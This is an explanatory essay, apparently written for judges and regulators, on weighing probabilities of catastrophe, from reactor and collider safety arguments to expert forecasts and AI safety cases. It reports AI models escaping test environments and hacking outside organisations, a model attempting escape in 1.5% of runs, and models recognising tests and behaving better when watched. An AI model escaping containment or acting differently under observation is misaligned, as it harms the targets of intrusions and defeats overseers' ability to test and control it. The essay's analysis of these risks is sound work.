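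Analysts can add such probabilities. Twenty near misses that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming an accident amount to 0.02 expected accidents. If they happened over 1,000 reactor-years of operation, the estimated rate is one accident in 50,000 reactor-years, even though no accident has happened.

The number of incidents matters much less than how serious they are. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that only 262 of 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005 passed the one-in-a-million threshold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk.

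The method's accuracy depends on the plant model. Most of the NRC's models still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, and the agency didn't finish adding earthquakes until December 2017. The programme also excludes security-related reports, so its results don't cover sabotage. An AI version that excluded such reports would miss most misuse.

### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026), the models were looking for material to help them complete the test, and the company called the incident "unprecedented".

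Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had hacked outside organisations. None of the organisations had noticed. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm running the tests.

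Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be between about one in 16,000 and one in 230,000. That range applies only to tests like these, for which Anthropic had relaxed its usual safeguards. The three incidents also arose from the same misunderstanding, so they are weaker evidence than three unrelated failures would be.

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to *Scoop*, Mills's (2026) article for the news site Axios. The incidents included failed attempts to get past safeguards, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Mills also cites Anthropic's finding that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a test environment in 1.5% of runs, in experiments where escaping was the only way to finish the task.

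That 1.5% is about 700 times Anthropic's July rate, but the two figures are compatible. The 1.5% measures attempts in experiments designed to provoke them, while Anthropic's rate measures successful intrusions across a large set of tests. A company that tests aggressively and records every attempt will also report more incidents than one that rarely looks for them. A judge therefore needs to know how many runs there were, what counted as an incident and how hard the testers were trying to cause one.

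The incidents are strong evidence for one part of a loss-of-control claim, that current models can get out of a test environment and attack real systems. Until July, a developer could respond that this had happened only in simulations. The incidents are weaker evidence that models tend to resist control. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and said that in most cases the models wrongly believed their surroundings were not real. But its older models continued after finding evidence that they had reached the open internet. The newest of the models stopped, which may be a sign of progress, but this is only one case.

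An analyst could not apply the NRC's method to these incidents, because nobody has the equivalent of a plant model for AI. Engineers broadly agree on what else has to fail before a reactor core melts, but there is no agreed list of what else would have to fail before an escaped AI agent caused mass deaths.

Analysts could feasibly do a more modest version by mapping the safeguards between a test run and serious damage to, for example, a payments network, and recording which ones failed in each incident. Suppose two safeguards did not fail in an incident, and each had a one-in-ten chance of failing. The chance that both would have failed is one in 100 if their failures are independent, but one in ten if whatever defeats one also defeats the other. Until someone does this work, the incidents are proof that containment failed, and that in some cases nobody noticed, but they are not enough to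 support a numerical probability of extinction.

A claimant may also want to cite OpenAI's response, which Mills reports was to pause training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In federal court, Rule 407 generally bars the use of such a precaution to prove fault, so that companies are not afraid to take one. The claimant could still use the pause to show that stopping was feasible if OpenAI denied that it was.

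### Model tests and theoretical arguments

A clean test record does not rule out rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 independent runs, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. (The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs.) At that rate, a model that people run a million times a day could misbehave about 1,000 times a day. The calculation also holds only if ordinary use resembles the tests, which is doubtful when models can recognise a test.

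A claimant who relies on a test designed to provoke bad behaviour has proof that the behaviour is possible, but still needs evidence of how often users or developers create similar conditions.

The main theoretical argument for the risk of losing control of AI is that a system can reach nearly any goal more easily if it stays switched on, gains resources and avoids interference. A capable system might therefore resist control even if nobody intended it to and it had no malice. Anthropic's statement that its models had no goals of their own does not refute this theory, because the theory implies that a model could be dangerous while carrying out exactly the task it was given. The incidents do not confirm the theory either, because the models' false belief that they were in a simulation explains most of what they did.

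The theory assumes that future systems will pursue their goals persistently and with little regard for other constraints. Whether they do so depends on how developers train them. A judge should ask the expert who relies on the theory what it predicted before the tests were run, and what result would have counted against it. An expert who can explain every result after the fact has given the court little reason to believe the theory.

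### Two attempts to collect expert opinion

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other threats, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. Hadshar describes a four-stage process designed to reward accuracy. Participants could also earn money for persuading others in the tournament.

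The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports median estimates from experts and superforecasters. The experts estimated a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The superforecasters' estimates were 9% and 1%. These figures cover all causes, but the two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds during four months of argument.

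The experts were not a random sample. In the comments below the announcement, one reader quotes the tournament's report as saying that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. In a related survey, members of the public who gave odds ("1 in X") put the risk about a million times lower than those who gave percentages. An FRI employee thought the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants. A lawyer questioning an expert can test for this effect by asking for the same estimate in both forms.

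Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey in 2023, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A different group estimated the chance of this happening because humans failed to control AI, and its median was 10%, although an outcome with one specific cause cannot be more likely than the same outcome from any cause. Median dates for two very similar milestones also differed widely. They were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

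Surveys like these are good evidence that concern about AI catastrophe is common among people who build AI. But they don't reliably indicate how likely a catastrophe is, because the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded and most respondents have never had to defend their estimates.

### How the forecasts turned out

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts had given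 24.6%.

But both groups also expected too much progress in green technology, and they were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

Later reviews also found mostly underestimates. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had made his own predictions in March 2025, scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His own figures for the end of 2026, which assumed that existing trends would continue, were also too low.

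Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is more favourable to the forecasters. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their one large miss was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This miss is concerning because cyberattacks are among the main catastrophic harms that people claim AI could cause.

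The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel raised its estimate of AI's impact by 2040, with superforecasters raising theirs more than experts did. Assuming that most panelists will agree by 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey defined AGI as an AI system that can outperform professionals in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost.

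The panel also predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The medians were between three and four hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open.

An agency can reasonably infer that a dangerous capability may arrive earlier than the median forecast, and should plan its reviews accordingly. It should not infer that the risk of extinction is higher than forecasters think, because a forecaster who is wrong about how soon models will master mathematics can still be right that people will keep them under control.

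### Why short-range skill may not carry over

The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between the tournament participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risk. Choosing among them by past accuracy would therefore not have consistently favored either those who were more worried about extinction or those who were less worried.

Forecasters learn from feedback, which they can't get on predictions of extinction. Short-range questions also reward people for extending trends or assuming that nothing unusual will happen. This approach works in most years, but it doesn't help predict whether something unusual is about to happen. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for better forecasting tournaments, concedes that long-range debates tend to stall because there is no reliable way to weigh competing claims.

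Waiting for more years of evidence doesn't help much. Suppose Clara puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year, David puts it at 0.1%, and ten years pass without one. Clara's estimate implies a 90.4% chance of ten safe years (0.99^10), and David's implies a 99.0% chance (0.999^10). The ten safe years were therefore only about 1.1 times as likely on David's estimate as on Clara's. A judge who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right would now give David 52% and Clara 48%. It would take about 330 safe years for the evidence to favour David by 20 to one.

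A developer's record of ten safe years is almost no evidence against a claimed risk of 1% a year. It is much stronger evidence against a claimed risk of 30% a year, which would make ten safe years less than 3% likely.

### Putting estimates on the same scale

Local News Matters reported that OpenAI's lawyer attributed to Stuart Russell a risk estimate of 1% to 3% a year. That range shows how yearly risks add up, although the judge excluded the opinion that relied on such figures.

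An annual risk of 1% to 3% compounds to about 10% to 26% over ten years. At 1% a year, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90.4%, so the chance of a catastrophe is 9.6%. At 3% a year, those chances are 73.7% and 26.3%. Multiplying the annual risk by ten would give 30% at the upper end, which is too high because it counts the risk in years after a catastrophe has already happened.

The same arithmetic can convert estimates that experts stated over different periods, if the risk is spread evenly.

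| Estimate | Yearly risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Range attributed to Russell: 1% to 3% a year | 1% to 3% | 10% to 26% |
| Tournament experts, extinction from any cause: 6% by 2100 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction from any cause: 1% by 2100 | 0.013% | 0.13% |
| AI researchers in the 2023 survey, extinction or similar loss of power from AI: 5% within 100 years | 0.05% | 0.5% |

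The lower end of the range attributed to Russell is more than ten times the tournament experts' figure, even though the experts' figure includes nuclear war and disease. A listener comparing "1%" with "6%" could easily think that Russell was more optimistic than the experts.

Spreading the risk evenly over the years simplifies the arithmetic but may be wrong. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only in the 2040s might accept the 6% and still think the risk over the next ten years is close to zero. The risk may also depend mostly on one unknown fact, such as whether a common way of training models makes them resist control. In that case, an experiment that settled the fact would tell us far more about the risk than waiting another decade.

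### Whether the numbers are fit for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered three ways to make such an estimate. The first is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but human extinction by AI has no close precedent. The second is to calculate from established theory, as physicists do when they predict an asteroid's path, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgment, but nobody can check how accurate a forecaster's judgment is for an event this rare. They also argued that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom based on an estimate that reasonable people can reject.

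When Narayanan and Kapoor called AI a "normal technology", they were not predicting that all will be well. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) stresses that by "normal" they do not mean predictable.

Defenders of such estimates reply that a probability is a precise way to state a belief, and that "a small but real chance" is just as subjective and harder to criticise. The blogger Scott Alexander had made this case a few months before the essay. Some forecasters have also been shown to be good at predicting political events with no exact precedent. Engineers estimated the risk of reactor meltdowns before many had happened, by breaking the accident into parts they could study.

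Another reply is that an agency cannot avoid the decision by refusing to use a number. If it leaves a model on the market because nobody knows the risk, it has in practice treated the risk as acceptable.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a bare percentage for extinction is unreliable, and *Musk v. Altman* suggests that courts may reach the same result under the rules of evidence. Their argument is weaker against an estimate of a particular step toward catastrophe, such as how often novices succeed with a model's help, because others can repeat the measurement. It also applies to developers, who can't reliably claim that the risk is one in a million if nobody can reliably put it at 5%. Under a statute that requires the developer to prove safety, that uncertainty would count against the developer.

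### Structured expert elicitation

Agencies can use expert elicitation to obtain expert judgment more carefully than a survey would. An analyst defines each quantity precisely, gives all the experts the same background material, questions them separately and records their reasons. In some versions the experts then discuss their differences and answer again. The analyst combines the final answers by a rule chosen in advance.

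Roger Cooke, an American mathematician who worked at Delft in the Netherlands, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who perform better. He set it out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), and analysts have since used it for nuclear accidents, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. It works as follows:

1. Each expert answers a set of questions, often ten or more, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the expert does not.
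2. For each question the expert gives three figures: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one with a 50% chance, and a high one with a 95% chance.
3. The analyst calculates a calibration score, which is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.
4. The analyst also scores how narrow the expert's ranges are, because an expert who gives enormous ranges is seldom wrong but not very informative.
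5. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' answers to the questions that matter.

Suppose experts answer 20 test questions. A well-calibrated expert should have about 18 of the correct answers fall within her ranges, one below and one above. Elena gets this result, with eight of the 18 in the lower half of her ranges and ten in the upper half, and her calibration score is 0.97. Frank's ranges are too narrow, and 12 of the correct answers fall outside them, six on each side. His score is about one in a million. Giving narrow ranges cannot make up for a score that low, so he has no influence on the result, however eminent he is.

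Frank's mistake is very common. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI. He reports in *Forecasting AI 2025 update* that on one question the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them. He found the same overconfidence on every question.

Cooke's supporters have found that his weights usually beat a simple average, though critics dispute how large the advantage is on questions not used to set the weights. For AI catastrophe, the harder problem is choosing the test questions. An analyst could use unpublished test results or next quarter's incident counts, but FRI's finding suggests that skill on those may not identify who is right about extinction. The method is therefore better suited to the individual steps of a claim. Experts could estimate how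 many attackers would try to use a model, or how long a developer would take to notice an escape, and an analyst could test people with relevant experience on similar questions.

According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report on its expert panel after a critic, who writes as titotal, pointed out a wording error. The error involved a question framed as a prediction of other people's answers. Even careful organisations can make such mistakes, so an agency should publish its exact questions to help others spot them.

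### Questions for anyone who offers a number

These questions apply equally to a claimant who says 10% and a developer who says "effectively zero".

- **What exactly would happen, and by when?** "Really badly" is not an event, and a probability with no date cannot be converted to any other period.
- Is the estimate your own? If not, do you know how the person who made it arrived at it?
- Does it cover all AI or only this defendant's model? How much of the risk would the proposed order remove?
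- What is the same estimate as a yearly risk, as a ten-year risk and as odds of one in something? A witness who is surprised by the conversions has probably not thought much about the number.
- **Which steps have you measured, and which have you judged?** Change the most doubtful one to the least favourable value you consider reasonable, and report the new total.
- If you rely on incidents, how many runs did they come from, who decided what counted, and which safeguards held?
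- How have your earlier predictions about AI turned out, including those you have left out of your report? How often did your 90% ranges contain the answer?
- What could happen in the next six months that would double your estimate or halve it?
- If your figure is very small, how likely is it that the argument behind it is wrong?

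## Testing an argument that a technology is safe

A laboratory or company that calls a catastrophic risk negligible relies on an argument that may be wrong. If the stated risk is tiny, the chance of a mistake in the argument can be far larger, and a judge or agency has to take both into account.

### Allowing for a flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's reasoning is sound. A reader who wants the total risk has to add two products:

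Total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying the last two numbers gives a one-in-a-million risk from a flawed argument. The case in which the argument is sound adds slightly less than one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

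The correction hardly matters for larger risks. On the same assumptions, a stated risk of 1 in 100 stays at about 1 in 100. The correction matters most for claims of zero risk, because an argument that a catastrophe is impossible rules it out only if the argument is sound.

Ord and colleagues looked at other fields to find out how often careful work is wrong. Medical journals retract about 6 papers in 100,000, but one statistical study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Safety reports may be more reliable than any of these, but probably not by a factor of thousands.

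An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory didn't include heat from radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, understood the physics, but their model left out reactions in one form of lithium. The bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric.

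A second safety argument reduces the risk of relying on a flawed one if it doesn't share the first argument's assumptions. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 1 million.

The weakest part of the formula is the risk of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what this risk is for particle colliders, so a claimant could insert a large number and make almost anything look too dangerous. They respond that dropping a pencil, for example, is no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it, because there is no plausible way it could do so. A claimant therefore needs a credible mechanism of harm before the formula is useful, which is close to what Germany's constitutional court required in the collider case.

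*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues instead that, for AI, the worry that imaginary disasters could block everything is irrelevant when the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. But those probabilities come mostly from surveys and personal judgment, so a claimant still has to defend them.

### How the collider arguments changed

No court examined the physics in the collider lawsuits, but other physicists did, and they found mistakes in several of the safety arguments.

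The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York began operating in 2000. The main fear was that it would create a strangelet, the lump of exotic matter that later featured in the Hawaii lawsuit. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explained that a strangelet disaster would require four conditions. Strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, a collision would have to be able to produce one, and the lump would have to be negatively charged. They thought each of these unlikely, and considered the theory sufficient to exclude any danger.

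They also relied on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that cause similar collisions. Over five billion years, iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10^28 times without turning the Moon into strange matter. Three physicists at CERN made a related argument that if cosmic rays produced dangerous strangelets in space, new stars would absorb them and blow up, and astronomers would see far more exploding stars than they do.

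Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that both groups misunderstood what their figures meant. The CERN group put the risk over the collider's planned ten years at less than 2 in 100 million, and concluded that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. But 500 million years contains 50 million ten-year periods, and at 2 in 100 million each they add up to one expected catastrophe. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, a revised version dropped the phrase and gave a recalculated limit of about 1 in 100,000. With six billion people alive at the time, that limit still allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths.

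These figures are upper limits, and the true risk may well be zero. Kent thought that anyone who relies on a limit alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the true risk were that high. He also noted that the Moon's survival only weakly supported the stated limit, because the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving even if the risk were exactly that high. A limit with 95% confidence would be about three times higher.

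According to Kent, the US government relied partly on the first version when it authorised the collider, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, adds that the laboratory later upgraded the collider and extended its programme without a new safety assessment. A court should therefore check which version of an argument the decision-maker relied on, and whether that version covers the machine now in use.

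Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a deeper problem, which is that the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such catastrophes are rare, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. The survival of other planets and stars mostly avoids this problem, except for a catastrophe that would destroy everything at once. They argued instead that if catastrophes were frequent, most civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours, so the Earth's late formation suggests that catastrophes are rare. From this they derived an upper limit of one in a trillion a year on the risk of catastrophe from accelerators.

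Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that their replacement argument was also wrong. If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early, so the Earth's age is not evidence about the rate. Ord and colleagues, writing about undetected flaws, called the replacement a correction but warned that it might also contain a flaw.

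The argument that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was safe changed too. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson 2017) recounts that in 1999 physicists said no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole. In 2001 other physicists calculated that the LHC might make one if space has extra dimensions. CERN's 2003 review concluded that any black hole would evaporate through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. A leading physicist questioned the theory of Hawking radiation in 2004, and CERN commissioned more work.

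In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays striking the Earth had already produced as many comparable collisions as about 100,000 LHC programmes would. They acknowledged a gap in this argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might pass straight through the planet, while one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. They closed the gap with a longer paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, which showed that white dwarfs and neutron stars, which still exist, are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes.

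Ellis and colleagues still expected Hawking radiation to destroy any black holes, and added the argument about stars in case it did not. Johnson is therefore wrong to write that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation. Adding an argument is better than replacing one, because the safety case then fails only if both arguments do. Ord and colleagues praised this layered approach but still wanted more analysis. They calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw in the argument was 1 in 10,000, then the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. Nobody had shown that it was, though nobody had produced a worked-out theory in which all the layers failed, either.

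### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked a team led by Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineer, to estimate the risk of serious reactor accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work, published the result in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study.

The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safety system and traces it back to the broken parts or human errors that could cause it. The team multiplied the probabilities along each branch and estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. It expected most meltdowns to kill few people. For 100 reactors, it put the chance of an accident that quickly killed 1,000 or more people at about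 one in a million a year, roughly the same as its estimate for a meteorite killing that many. The executive summary featured this comparison, which left out deaths from cancer years later.

The NRC then asked a group led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to review the study. The group reported in September 1978. It approved of the diagrams and wanted the NRC to use them more. It could not tell whether the estimate of core melts was too high or too low, but it was certain that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. It also found that some of the data were poor, the calculations were hard to follow, and the study's executive summary described the report badly.

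One difficulty was that a single cause could disable several safety systems at once. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to some cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment for one reactor. Multiplying the failure rates of those systems as if they were independent would have made this seem almost impossible.

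In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, though it kept using the methods. About ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. Misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted, but little radiation escaped.

American power reactors had by then run for perhaps 450 reactor-years, so the study's figure implied only about a 2% chance of a core melt in that time. One accident can't refute such an estimate, but this one made the Lewis group's complaint about uncertainty look justified. However, the study had identified small leaks and operator error as bigger dangers than the huge pipe breaks that regulators focused on, and the Lewis group had complained that the NRC was not acting on this finding. The study was thus a better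 guide to how an accident would happen than to how often one would. A judge who receives a similar study should give more weight to its accident sequences than to its overall accident probability, and should not rely on the summary.

### Johnson's method for judges who cannot check the science

*Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) summarises a 2009 proposal by Eric Johnson, then a law professor at the University of North Dakota, that courts examine the people and institutions behind a safety argument. Johnson accepted that non-physicists, including himself, could not thoroughly evaluate CERN's safety argument. But he thought a judge could ask how settled the underlying theory was, how many chances there were for smaller errors, whether group pressure had discouraged doubts, and whether the reviewers had a stake in the answer.

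CERN does badly on some of these questions. The 2008 review had five authors, four of whom worked there. (Johnson's 2017 chapter counts all five as CERN physicists, but the review lists one at a Russian institute.) Outsiders are hard to find, because about half the world's particle physicists use CERN for their research and many of the others know physicists who do. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units failed in a test because of a simple imbalance of forces that its engineers and four engineering reviews had missed. CERN's chief scientific officer told a reporter that officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small.

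Johnson also looks for double standards. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act on a one-in-a-million chance that a private company's product will kill one person, but the Department of Energy started the Brookhaven collider with a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the risk to everybody. Individual experts can be inconsistent too. The physicist Lisa Randall dismissed the danger from the LHC in the same book where she criticised financial experts for ignoring unlikely events and having conflicts of interest.

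John Ellis, a CERN physicist and first author of the 2008 review, told Cartlidge that Johnson's article read like the prosecution in a television courtroom drama. He did not see how a court could avoid asking whether the science was right. Don Lincoln, a physicist at Fermilab, feared that a project's fate would depend on "a silver tongue instead of a scientific fact". Their objection is serious. Experts in every specialised field know one another and depend on the field for a living, so a hostile lawyer could use Johnson's questions to discredit sound work on vaccines or bridges. Critics also have loyalties and make mistakes. Kent's paper, for example, misstated the Brookhaven limit by a factor of two, and he corrected it only in 2015, after Johnson queried the figure.

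Johnson replies that a court does not become neutral by refusing to look at these factors. If it always defers, scientists alone judge the safety of their own experiments, while a court that stops whatever it can't understand lets any objector halt complicated research. He wanted a judge to hear the evidence before ruling, and did not ask for the LHC to be shut down.

The formula from Ord and colleagues shows a limit of this method. A conflict of interest or a history of errors is a reason to think that a safety argument is more likely to be flawed, but it is not evidence of how dangerous the technology would be if the argument were flawed. A claimant who has proved only that the reviewers were biased has therefore not proved a risk. The natural remedy for a biased review is an independent one, perhaps by a neutral panel. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at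 RHIC* recommends that one team make the case for safety and another look for flaws in it.

### How an AI safety case works

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal version to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers divide one main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each of them directly, and they often draw the argument as a diagram. They are supposed to keep the safety case up to date from the start of development until the system is retired, so a safety case at Brookhaven would have covered the upgrade.

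Suppose a developer wants to let Model M write and run code on the company's own computers for six months. The main claim is that this will not lead to a catastrophe. The developer might support it with three arguments:

1. Model M lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe this way.
2. Even if it had the ability, it has no tendency to try.
3. Even if it tried, monitoring and access limits would stop it in time.

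*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) warns against checking each safeguard alone, because safety depends on how filters, monitors, identity checks and incident response work together. Separate checks can miss a single event that disables several safeguards at once, such as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, which damaged the cables of multiple safety systems.

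Developers have started to publish arguments of roughly this kind. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by acting on their own, for example by sabotaging the company's work. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. It was only moderately confident that the models had no consistent dangerous goals and could not carry out complex sabotage undetected, so it added separate arguments about specific ways things might go wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

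A court may want a developer who calls a risk "very low" to give a number. But a small number is less reassuring than it looks, because the argument behind it may be flawed. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the safety case is flawed and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is. If the developer puts the risk at 1 in 1,000, assuming the safety case is sound, the total risk is about 1 in 500. If the developer's figure is 1 in a million, the total is still about 1 in 1,000. Making the developer's figure 1,000 times smaller only halves the total risk. To lower the total much further, the developer would have to show that the argument is less likely to be flawed, or that a flaw would be less likely to lead to catastrophe.

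Outsiders can check some premises of a safety case much more easily than others.

| Premise | Who can check it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Model M lacks a dangerous ability | Any competent expert once the model is on sale; before that, only testers the developer admits | The test protocol and enough time to try other methods |
| Model M has no harmful tendency | Outsiders in part | Tests in varied settings, and records of ordinary use that only the company holds |
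| Monitoring covers all internal use | An auditor, a regulator or an expert under a protective order | System logs and a list of anything the monitors do not cover |
| Staff would respond in time | The same people | Records of drills and of past incidents |

The company's own account may be wrong even about simple premises. For example, a safety case for the tests in which Anthropic's models carried out three break-ins would probably have listed the lack of an internet connection as a premise. That premise was false, and nobody would have found the mistake by studying the models.

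Johnson's questions also apply to AI developers. The people who write a safety case often own shares in the company and work to a release date. Developers used to argue for safety mainly from their models' lack of ability, but in 2025 several began to rely more on safeguards. This shift is less suspicious than what happened at CERN, where the theory changed while the machine stayed the same. AI models had become more capable, so the old argument no longer applied. A developer would deserve more suspicion if it dropped a failed argument but expressed the same confidence as before.

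### When a model may recognise the test

A passed test is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have failed it. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 10% chance that Model M tends to sabotage its users' work. A harmless model always passes the test, and a harmful model passes 5% of the time if it does not recognise the test. If Model M passes, the chance that it is harmful falls from 10% to about 0.6%.

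Now suppose that a harmful model would recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever it did. It would pass 81% of the time, and a pass would lower the agency's estimate of the chance that the model is harmful only from 10% to about 8%. Running the same test a thousand times would not help much if the model recognised it every time.

Researchers have evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside testing group, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In their tests, the rate of such behaviour by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested, and it was more likely to behave well when it did, so part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour in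 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model said so often that it might be in a test that Apollo doubted it could learn much without further experiments.

A model's ability to recognise tests can also undermine several premises at once. Suppose the developer gives each of the three arguments for Model M a 1-in-100 chance of failing and multiplies them to get one in a million. The arguments about ability and tendency both depend on tests, and a model that recognised a test might hide both. If there is a 1-in-20 chance that it has done so and that both arguments fail as a result, the chance that all three fail is at least 1 in 2,000 (1/20 × 1/100), which is 500 times the developer's figure. The third argument may not be fully independent either. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it, and a developer that used Model M to maintain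 its own monitoring would create a similar problem.

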